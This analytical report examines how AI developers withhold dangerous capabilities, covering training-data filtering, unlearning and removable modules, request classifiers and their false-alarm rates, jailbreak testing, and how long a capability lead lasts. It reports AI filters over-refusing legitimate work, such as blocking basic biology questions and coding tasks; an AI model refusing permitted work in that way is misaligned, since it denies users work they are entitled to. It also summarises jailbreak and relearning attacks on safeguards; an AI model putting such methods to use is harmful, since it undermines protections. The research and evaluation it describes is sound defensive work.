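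Anthropic's best public evidence on the pace is an index that combines many tests into one score. In April, Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend. If that had been the start of compounding, Mythos 5 should have been further above the trend in June, but it was above by about the same amount. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. That is reasonable, though two months is a short time to see a change. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, give or take about four points, and Mythos Preview scored 158.9. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty, so a modest acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

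A rival could close the gap by using the leader's model instead of its own, because it would then work at the leader's speed on steps the leader has already completed, which are easier. This is the best argument for a block like Fable's, and it holds even if progress never accelerates. But how far the rival's own models lag behind limits the block's benefit. OpenAI's models are about as capable as Anthropic's, so it gains little from Fable. By the estimate IAPS cites, Chinese developers are about seven months behind, so the block denies them at most the extra help that seven months of progress provides, and less if the fallback model is newer than their own best model. University groups that cannot train large models have the most to lose from the block, though they are the least likely to overtake Anthropic.

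## Can a dangerous capability be left out of a model without harming the rest?

Blocking requests leaves a dangerous ability in the model's weights. If developers could leave the ability out instead, they could release the model to everyone and even publish its weights. This is difficult because a model learns useful and dangerous things in the same training, often from the same text.

Developers can keep out or remove a dangerous capability at several stages. If the training data includes a scientific article about how a virus came to spread between mammals, a developer can remove the article before training (filtering). The developer can instead let the model learn from the article and later train it to lose what it learned (unlearning). A third option is to let only a reserved part of the network learn from the article, then delete that part before release. Models learn some abilities,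 such as hacking, from practice tasks as well as text, so a developer can also leave out those tasks.

Researchers mostly test these methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Many use WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, on which guessing scores 25%. They check for damage to other abilities with general exams such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. To see whether the removal lasts, they fine-tune the model on the missing subject and count how many tokens of text it takes to restore the ability.

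### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove biology related to weapons. A program searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two of the terms could go to a classifier, which judged whether the content was a concern. More than 90% of documents never needed the classifier, so it used less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two terms, about 8% to 9% of the total.

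The filtered models scored no better than chance on the weapons-related questions when they could not compare the possible answers. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general ability. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much fine-tuning in absolute terms, and that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect the training text to be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore gives the best protection where the missing knowledge is rare.

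Filtering gives very little protection if the user can supply the missing information. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the facts needed to answer them, but answered well once the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful topics, stopped models from using the abstract. But no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

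The paper argues that a person who can search for such a passage can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is less convincing for a highly capable model, which could explain the passage and apply it to a new case. O'Brien also warns that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve.

A restricted tier could make use of the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. The company would not have to train a second model, but it would have to guard the database about as carefully as it now guards its weights.

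Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic also tested filtering, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared models trained with and without it. The score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above chance. The unfiltered model scored so little above chance that the experiment can't show what filtering would do to a model with real expertise. The researchers left the effect of fine-tuning to future work.

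They also found that choosing a good filter is hard. A large model with written instructions was the best at recognising dangerous text among artificial examples, but when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model's dangerous knowledge rose slightly.

A filter also removes harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The rest is text that a biologist might want the model to know. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this loss of harmless text by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. When they filtered out medicine, their largest models would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to learn it to the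 usual level, and the effect grew with model size.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning takes much less compute than filtering because the developer can apply it to a finished model. In a common version, called RMU, further training pushes the model's internal response to dangerous text towards a random pattern while keeping its response to other text steady. The model then scores lower on dangerous questions, but much of the knowledge seems to stay in the weights.

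In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used RMU on the open-weight model Qwen3.5, which lowered its WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 44.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised the score back to 78.3%. A company that adapted such a model for its own business could therefore undo the protection accidentally.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the unlearning into pre-training. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. Their largest model had about a billion weights.

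This reduced the model's medical ability far more than filtering alone did, with little effect on general ability but a larger effect on biology, the nearest subject. The model's error on biology questions rose by about a third as much as its error on medical questions with filtering alone, and by about a seventh as much with the extra suppression. The extra suppression therefore made the removal more selective.

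### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Researchers have now tested several versions of gradient routing, the method that Wybitul considered still theoretical, on small models.

In ordinary training, every example can adjust any of the weights. Shilov and colleagues, working partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead reserved a small part of the network for biology. Training on an article labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. For articles clearly about something else, the reserved part was switched off, so the rest of the network had to work without it. Articles with no clear label could change any of the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

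The main advantage over filtering is that labelling mistakes do less harm. Once the reserved part begins to specialise, unlabelled articles on the same subject mostly change that part too. The researchers showed this by training a model of 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, with the aim of removing Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as if it had been trained on fewer than a million tokens of it. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

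A model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability, but one training run produced both a complete model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several subjects with a method called GRAM. The researchers added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to a model with 800 million weights. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering did, and the model still worked on the other subjects. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one model has 16 possible configurations. A virology laboratory, for example, could have the virology module without the cybersecurity one. In tests on models of up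 to 5 billion weights, the gap between having a module on and having it off grew with model size.

This would suit a restricted tier well, because someone who tricked the public version could not reach a module that wasn't running. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do with it. The cybersecurity text came from research papers, so deleting that module removed knowledge of the literature, which is different from removing the ability to break into a server.

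Both methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adapted the idea to models that have already been trained and that contain many small networks, called experts. A router in these models sends each token to a few experts. Their method, REX, copies the experts that receive dangerous text most often. Further training teaches dangerous material only to the copies and general material only to the originals. The developer deletes the copies before release and applies light unlearning to what remains.

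On Qwen3.5, deleting the copies lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than three points. After the same ordinary fine-tuning that undid RMU, the WMDP-Bio score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. However, REX reattaches the removable experts during later training and deletes them again afterwards, which someone with only the public weights could not do. The result is therefore better evidence that the removal lasts when the developer trains the model further than when an outsider does.

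### Comparing how long removals last

The table shows how much text on the removed subject each model needed before it matched an unfiltered one.

| Experiment | Weights | Subject | Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | Filtering | Still resistant at about 300 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Unlearning | 13 million |
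| | | | Filtering | 85 to 92 million |
| | | | Reserved part | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Filtering | 0.10 million |
| | | | Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| | | | Filtering with suppression | 2.1 million |

The results for filtering differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so token counts can only be compared within an experiment. One reason for the difference is that O'Brien and colleagues measured recovery with factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical papers. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts.

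Within each experiment, unlearning after training gives little lasting protection. Suppression during pre-training does much better, but even 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model first trained on, and medical papers are easy to find. None of these methods would stop a well-resourced group that had both the weights and the missing material.

### How much Evo 2 relearned

Filtering has held up less well in biological design tools. Evo 2's training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the missing abilities could return in a version with 7 billion weights.

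One test compared Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the mutations perfectly, and 0 that its ranking was useless. Evo 2 scored 0.034 as released and 0.164 after further training, close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses. But 0.164 is still a weak correlation, so the filter had removed only a modest ability.

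The model readily regained the ability to predict a viral species' genome after training on other species in the same genus. Training on other genera helped much less, with an improvement of about 20% in one family of viruses and no significant improvement in another. Wei and colleagues also found that the original Evo 2, without further training, already held internal information about the effects of mutations. That information was about as useful as what an unfiltered model provides.

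Chan and colleagues describe similar results. Another group retrained Evo 2 and gave it a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Testers got ESM3, a protein model, to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts, even though its developers had removed the relevant sequences from the training data.

The result probably differs from that of *Deep Ignorance* because a language model can't work out the outcome of a particular experiment from unrelated text, whereas a design tool can learn a good deal about a missing virus from the sequences that remain, since related organisms have similar genes and proteins. To remove the ability thoroughly, a developer would have to leave out so many related sequences that the tool would lose much of its value for medicine.

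### Opus 5 and hacking

Anthropic released Opus 5, a leading commercial model, in July 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, the company had avoided training it directly on offensive hacking tasks. Anthropic then tested how well the model could find flaws in open-source software and exploit them with little human guidance. Opus 5 found flaws at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5 but was well behind at turning them into working exploits. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's hacking ability to the model's broader improvement.

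*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on an index of economically useful tasks, while Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, scored 60. Leaving out offensive training therefore seems to have done little harm to Opus 5's general ability. It also seems to have had little effect on the model's ability to find flaws in code, which relies on the close reading that any good programming model learns.

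Building an exploit takes further steps, because an attacker has to get past one defence after another and a mistake at any stage can ruin the attempt. Cheng and colleagues gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview went on to take full control of the program under the standard test conditions, which it did for 21 of the flaws. Practice is likely to help more with building exploits than with reading code.

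Still, Opus 5 is an imperfect experiment. It is a separate, cheaper model, so it may differ from Mythos 5 in size and in other parts of its training. And if Mythos Preview became good at exploits without explicit training, as Anthropic maintains, the lack of such training can't be the whole reason Opus 5 fell short. Either something else about the Mythos models matters, or Beren was right to suspect special training. Only Anthropic could settle this, by training the same model with and without the offensive tasks.

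Even a partial separation had practical benefits. Anthropic set looser hacking safeguards on Opus 5 and expected them to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Ordinary users may search source code for flaws, which is all that many defenders need, though the classifiers still block exploits and penetration tests. Defenders who have to prove that a flaw is exploitable gain less, because even vetted users can't get access to a skill that the model lacks.

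The benefits may not last through many generations of models, since Opus 5.5 had already overtaken Mythos 5.1 on CyScenarioBench by October.

### Why knowledge is easier to remove than skill

These experiments suggest that developers can withhold knowledge more easily than skill. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works on scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. It works poorly on general tendencies, such as toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Programming skill is similar, since it comes from a vast amount of ordinary code.

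In a test of GRAM on children's stories, Roland and colleagues trained one model without any stories about deadlines. It still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training. Filtering had removed every deadline story, but the model learned most of what it needed from other stories, including a general ability to follow a plot.

If dangerous skills come from general ability, they should improve as general models improve. The available evidence is consistent with this but indirect. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's general models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. The value the models could steal in simulation doubled about every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months after it. On a larger exploit test with 898 flaws, Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times and Mythos Preview 157 times. But general and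 dangerous skills can also rise together because developers improve every part of training at once. Opus 5 is better evidence, because its skill at finding flaws rose even though Anthropic had left out the offensive tasks.

Opus 5 also shows that a model's capabilities don't all improve together. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that the model is worse than Fable 5 at recalling facts, despite its slightly higher general score. Anthropic judged it less dangerous in biology and let it answer biology questions that Fable 5 would have passed to another model. One model can't establish a pattern, but we would expect this if danger in biology depended heavily on specialised knowledge.

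Of the three domains, biology is therefore the easiest to separate, at least in language models. Much of the danger comes from uncommon facts, which developers can filter out with little loss of programming or general reasoning ability. The filtering mainly makes the model less useful to biologists, and it protects less if users can find the missing facts and paste them into the prompt. Biological design tools are harder to limit because they can infer so much from related sequences.

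Hacking comes second. A developer may be able to delay a model's skill at building exploits by leaving that practice out of its training, but the ability to find flaws comes with the ability to program well. Filtering the training data would help little because an attacker can supply the missing information, as with the React exploit.

AI research is probably the hardest capability to leave out because much of the work is ordinary programming, though none of these experiments tried to remove it. A developer could leave out some specialised knowledge, such as its own unpublished training methods. The Lisp module in GRAM stood in for knowledge of this kind. A model without such knowledge could still write training code, run experiments and learn from any research paper that a user gave it.

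## How well can filters tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones?

Developers can leave only some dangerous abilities out of a model, so they rely on filters to keep the rest from the public. A filter can miss a dangerous request or raise a false alarm by blocking a legitimate one. A stricter setting reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Reducing both requires a filter that is better at telling dangerous requests from legitimate ones.

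### From request to block

Anthropic checks for hacking requests on its public models in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple test that uses the numbers inside Claude's network as the model processes a request. Because the network has to calculate those numbers anyway, the probe adds little computation and can check all traffic. When it flags an exchange, a separate language model examines it more closely, and the two results together determine whether to block it. The second stage can correct the probe's false alarms but can't catch requests the probe missed, so the probe has to be set to flag too much.

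Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden hacking exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works mostly on its own, because such tasks could enable widespread abuse.

When a filter blocks a request, the developer can refuse it, pass it to a less capable model or give a weaker answer. Anthropic says that on Fable 5.1, the fallback model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another block because the original request is still in the conversation. Software that calls Fable directly receives only a notice of the block, unless its programmer has set up a fallback.

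A weaker answer might give only general background or leave out important details. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to biology research questions, 15.8% of responses only partly complied. Users may not notice that something is missing, which was one objection to Fable's original hidden limits on AI research.

### Guessing at intent

As with the React exploit, a filter usually can't judge a user's purpose from a single request. Developers therefore look for features that are more common in attackers' requests.

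One such feature is the form of the software. Programmers write source code and then compile it into a binary, the version that computers run. A company checking its own product normally has the source code, while an attacker often has only the binary. Anthropic therefore lets anyone use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws but blocks the same search in binaries. It accepts that this stops some harmless work. The rule can also let attackers through, since they can read the source code of open-source software.

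Filters can badly misjudge harmless work, as happened with a coding test called ProgramBench. The test gives a model a binary and its documentation, and the model has to write new source code for a program that behaves the same way. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 100% of this test. Starting from a binary probably made the work look like an attacker's.

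### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even an accurate filter raises many false alarms when few requests are malicious. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter therefore blocks 990 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about one in eleven blocked requests is malicious.

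If only 100 of the million requests were malicious, about one in a hundred blocked requests would be malicious, even though the filter was as accurate as before. A high share of mistaken blocks therefore doesn't prove that a filter is bad. Whether the false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm a missed request could do. Sending 9,990 harmless questions to a slightly weaker model is a small sacrifice for stopping an epidemic, but a large one for stopping petty fraud.

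Account history can help by showing whether flags form a pattern. Suppose a user sends 100 legitimate requests, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. Only about one such user in 300 would get five or more flags. Someone who sent ten malicious requests would almost certainly get at least five. This is partly why Anthropic stores Fable traffic for 30 days, and OpenAI gives its monitoring systems more context for accounts it considers high risk.

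Some users trigger more false alarms than others. A virologist doing legitimate work might be flagged five times in a morning, and that history would make them look like an attacker. Identity checks help because they give the developer a reason to treat the virologist's flags differently.

Suppose vetted users send 50,000 of the million requests. Many of these users are security testers and biologists, so the filter wrongly flags 10% of their legitimate requests. Vetting has kept out most malicious users, so only 10 of the 50,000 requests are malicious. The table compares filtering everyone's requests with exempting vetted users.

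| Invented example | Filter for everyone | Vetted users exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 990 | 980 |
| Malicious requests answered | 10 | 20 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,990 | 4,991 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 1 in 11 | 1 in 6 |

Exempting 5% of the traffic from the filter halves the false alarms but doubles the number of malicious requests that get an answer, because the filter no longer catches the few that come from vetted users. That number would rise further if the vetting let more malicious users in. A developer can limit the increase by loosening the filter for vetted users instead of removing it, as Anthropic does at its lower levels of access for hacking.

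### False alarms on Fable 5

According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average when the model launched in June. thezvi points out that the vast majority of requests are not malicious and wants the company to reduce the rate to 1% and then 0.1%, but understands why it prioritizes catching dangerous requests. The average can also hide large differences between users, since a biologist might see a block in almost every session while someone drafting letters might never see one.

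The rate was much higher on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks that models carry out by typing commands to a computer. The tasks include computational biology, physics simulation and speeding up programs on graphics chips. When Anthropic ran the test in July, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of the calls to the model, across 26% of the attempts. Opus 5's classifiers flagged 5% of calls, across 4% of attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no safety classifiers. Fable 5's flagged attempts were longer than average, since 26% of the attempts contained at least 42% of the calls. People who give a model long technical tasks may therefore face more false alarms than the average for all sessions suggests.

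The blocks probably lowered Fable 5's score, because flagged calls went to Opus 4.8, which scored only 18.7% on its own. Fable 5 scored 33.7%, while the cheaper Opus 5 scored 44.4%. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gap came from the fallback, because Opus 5 might have done better on these tasks even without the blocks. A buyer or regulator would also want to know how many dangerous requests a filter misses, and GPT-5.6 Sol's clean record can't show that because the test used harmless tasks.

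The company Mercor also ran its own benchmarks on Fable 5 before and after the June interruption. When the model returned, Anthropic had added a new hacking classifier that flagged more harmless programming requests. Fable's software engineering score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, though it still beat Opus 4.8 by 9.5 points. Its scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed, so the classifier mainly affected programmers.

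Results for Opus 5 suggest that a developer can avoid many of these false alarms. Anthropic found that Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as large a share of harmful hacking requests as Fable 5's, while blocking far less defensive programming. Part of the improvement came from allowing searches for flaws in source code. Anthropic used a language model to decide which sessions were purely defensive, so any mistakes this model shared with the classifiers would not show up in the results.

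In September, Anthropic deliberately kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, so its filters continued to block some harmless or borderline requests. They still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's filters had at launch, but more than Opus 5's.

### The biology change in August

Fable 5's filters were broadest in biology when the model launched. Understanding AI cited the question "What is protein?" as an example of their strictness. On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

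To build the new version, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, wrote new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the retrained classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and on dual-use research.

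If the new classifier catches the same dangerous requests as the old one, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary, which is roughly what one would expect from the invented example. But Anthropic did not publish the share of dangerous requests each version missed, so outsiders can't tell whether fallbacks fell entirely because the classifier became more accurate or partly because Anthropic accepted more risk.

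The change also lets Fable help doctors and nurses with more clinical tasks. It helps professional virologists and drug designers much less, because Anthropic blocks their work on purpose and a more precise classifier would still block it.

### Comparing models with BioTIER

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, developed BioTIER to test models for both kinds of mistake, answering dangerous questions and refusing harmless ones. Fifteen experts wrote 542 questions by hand. Of these, 249 seek the most dangerous information, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens, and 149 concern dual-use research. A public model should refuse both groups and answer the other 144, which are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put every question to each of 52 models ten times, mostly in spring 2026, and retested four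 models in July.

| Model | Risky questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first test | 45.5% | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July | 73.5% | Within about 2 points of the first test |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

The models that refused the largest share of risky questions also refused the largest share of harmless ones. Their mistakes were mostly on questions close to the boundary between the two, not on biology in general. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* therefore calls the trade-off "real but bounded". Google made Gemini much stricter with almost no increase in refusals of harmless questions, which supports this view. The change coincided with refusals from a filter outside the model, which had played no part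 in the first test. Gemini still refused far fewer risky questions than the strictest Claude models, so its result doesn't show that a model could be as strict as they are without refusing more harmless questions.

Stricter filters can also share a blind spot. One topic, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the risky questions that the four strictest Claude models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it. The invented example assumed that misses were spread evenly, but someone asking about such a topic could get an answer nearly every time.

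Results also depend heavily on which harmless questions a test uses. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless questions, yet in *RefusalBench* it refused 57.9% of prompts written to be legitimate research requests. It refused a smaller share of the borderline prompts, 51.9%, whereas a good filter would refuse more of them. The most likely reason for the gap between the tests is that BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, so a model could answer a student's questions well and still refuse a working scientist's requests. The tests also used different settings and judged answers differently, which could explain the gap instead.

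Rankings are also unstable. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's risky questions and came second among 13 models, but more than a dozen models in SecureBio's larger comparison had scored higher. Developers can also change a filter without releasing a new model. Between the spring and July tests, the share of risky questions refused fell by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 12 for xAI's Grok 4.20.

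BioTIER measures whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is correct or useful to an attacker. Each test is a single English message, with no follow-up questions or attempts to trick the model.

### Resistance to deliberate attack

People who want a forbidden answer may use a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to help despite its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests. The table shows the main published results for hacking safeguards.

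| Who tested | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses | Fable 5 | More than 1,000 hours of attempts | No universal jailbreak |
| An outside partner that Anthropic did not name | Fable 5 | Single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques | No harmful request answered |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A brief first period of testing | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
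| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own set of jailbreak attempts | 91.5% refused |

Anthropic published the first three results and OpenAI the fourth, so even the outside tests reached the public through the developers. Each test used different attacks, so the scores can't be used to rank the companies. Single requests are also an easier test for a filter than a long conversation, in which an attacker can adapt to each refusal. The institute's result deserves extra weight because its testers made progress in a short time, whereas bug bounty participants found no universal attack in over 1,000 hours.

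Anthropic tested Fable 5 against a persistent automated attacker, which had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could start again after being blocked. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than the company's earlier public models did. In June, Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks. It runs the bug bounty and outside tests partly because its own attackers may overlook methods that other people would try.

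Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A critical jailbreak would be serious on all four counts. Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but this doesn't rule out narrower ones or ones that take more effort.

Determined testers still find gaps in these safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it tries to make the remaining ones slow and laborious enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. This approach suits hacking better than biology, because an attack on many targets gives the developer many chances to notice, while a single success in biology may be enough to cause serious harm.

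## What determines how long a lead lasts?

Even if nobody breaks a safeguard, it keeps a capability from the public only until someone else offers the same capability without one. A developer can be ahead in two senses. The fixed-capability lead is the time between when one group reaches a given capability and when others do. The relative lead is how far the best restricted model is ahead of the best freely available one at a given moment.

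People who say that a restricted tier has "kept ahead" often confuse how long the tier has led with how long each ability stayed exclusive to it. Suppose a developer's restricted models gain a new dangerous ability every six months, and open-weight models match each one nine months later. The restricted tier could go on for many years always having at least one ability that the public lacks, but no ability would stay exclusive for more than nine months. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old software would face attackers with each of these abilities before it was ready, however good the newest restricted model was.

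### Why an ability can spread while the leader stays ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both can happen at once. Their theory concerns compute, the computing power that a developer uses to train a model. Better chips provide more compute per dollar, and better training methods get more performance from the same compute. If a developer invests *i* dollars, the performance *p* of its model is

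*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into calculations and *f*ₐ converts calculations into performance. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

These improvements make any given level of performance cheaper, so more groups can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements also give every budget more performance, so the richest developers reach new abilities first, which is called the performance effect. In the paper's example, a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual all want an ability that requires a certain level of performance. The large developer reaches that level after one round of improvements, the company after a second and the individual after a third. By then, the large developer's models are far more capable.

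In the example, everyone's spending stays constant, but the leaders' actual spending has risen steeply, which widens their relative lead. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023.

The relative lead can also shrink if an ability has a ceiling, because the leader then gains little from further improvement while followers keep catching up. Classifiers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues similarly that, for AI in general, each extra dollar of compute buys less improvement, so cheap "meek" models will eventually approach the best ones.

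Whether the gap closes depends partly on how one measures it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. On this scale, capability rises by roughly the same amount each time compute grows tenfold. A leader that always has ten times as much compute as a follower, and equally good methods, therefore stays the same distance ahead. But it has to keep multiplying its spending as fast as the follower does, and nobody can do that forever. In theory, a relative lead could plausibly last several years, but not indefinitely.

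### How long a smaller follower takes

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that the leader used to reach some dangerous ability. If better methods divide the compute needed by *g* each year, the follower can reach the ability after

*t* = 12 × log 10 / log *g* months.

If *g* is 3, the compute needed falls to a third after one year, a ninth after two, and a tenth after about 25 months. A follower with a hundredth of the compute would take twice as long as one with a tenth.

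Estimates of *g* differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a set performance halved about every eight months, which makes *g* roughly 3. The uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months would put the follower's wait between 17 and 47 months. The study covered only pre-training, so it missed any gains from better post-training.

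*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that *g* is about 6. It measured how much extra compute improved models within three Llama families, then attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. Because it used so few families, the range is very wide, from 1 to 50. If *g* were 1, the follower would never catch up without more compute.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. It looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on an index of AI ability. It then measured how fast this minimum fell. The median rate was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

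| Annual gain in efficiency (*g*) | Source | Wait if the follower's compute stays the same | Wait if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 25 months | 15 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 15 months | 11 months |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 10 months | 8 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 6 months |

MIRI's method fits the question best because it measures how quickly others catch up with an existing ability. Followers already know that the ability is possible, and they can train on the leader's answers. But the method is very noisy. One score gave a rate of about 2 and another about 30,000. A commenter on the full post suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, caused the high figures. Removing them left the median at 16 and lowered the weighted average to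 44. The commenter still considered the method unreliable but agreed that a rate of 3 was too low for catching up.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is close to the bottom row of the table, but it is only one case, and a company building on its own earlier work has advantages that an outsider lacks.

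Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. At that rate, our follower would wait 12 months, with a likely range of 7 to 40. A year seems a reasonable working figure, but it is based on a best guess rather than a measurement.

### What the sum leaves out

The simple sum's most important omission is growth in the follower's compute. The last column of the table assumes, as an illustration, that this compute doubles each year. On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points, and the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year. By these figures, a follower that always had a tenth of the leader's compute would be about eight months behind, compared with 15 months if its compute did not grow.

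Cheaper hardware also helps a follower on a fixed budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. In the slowest case in the table, this would shorten the wait from 25 months to 20.

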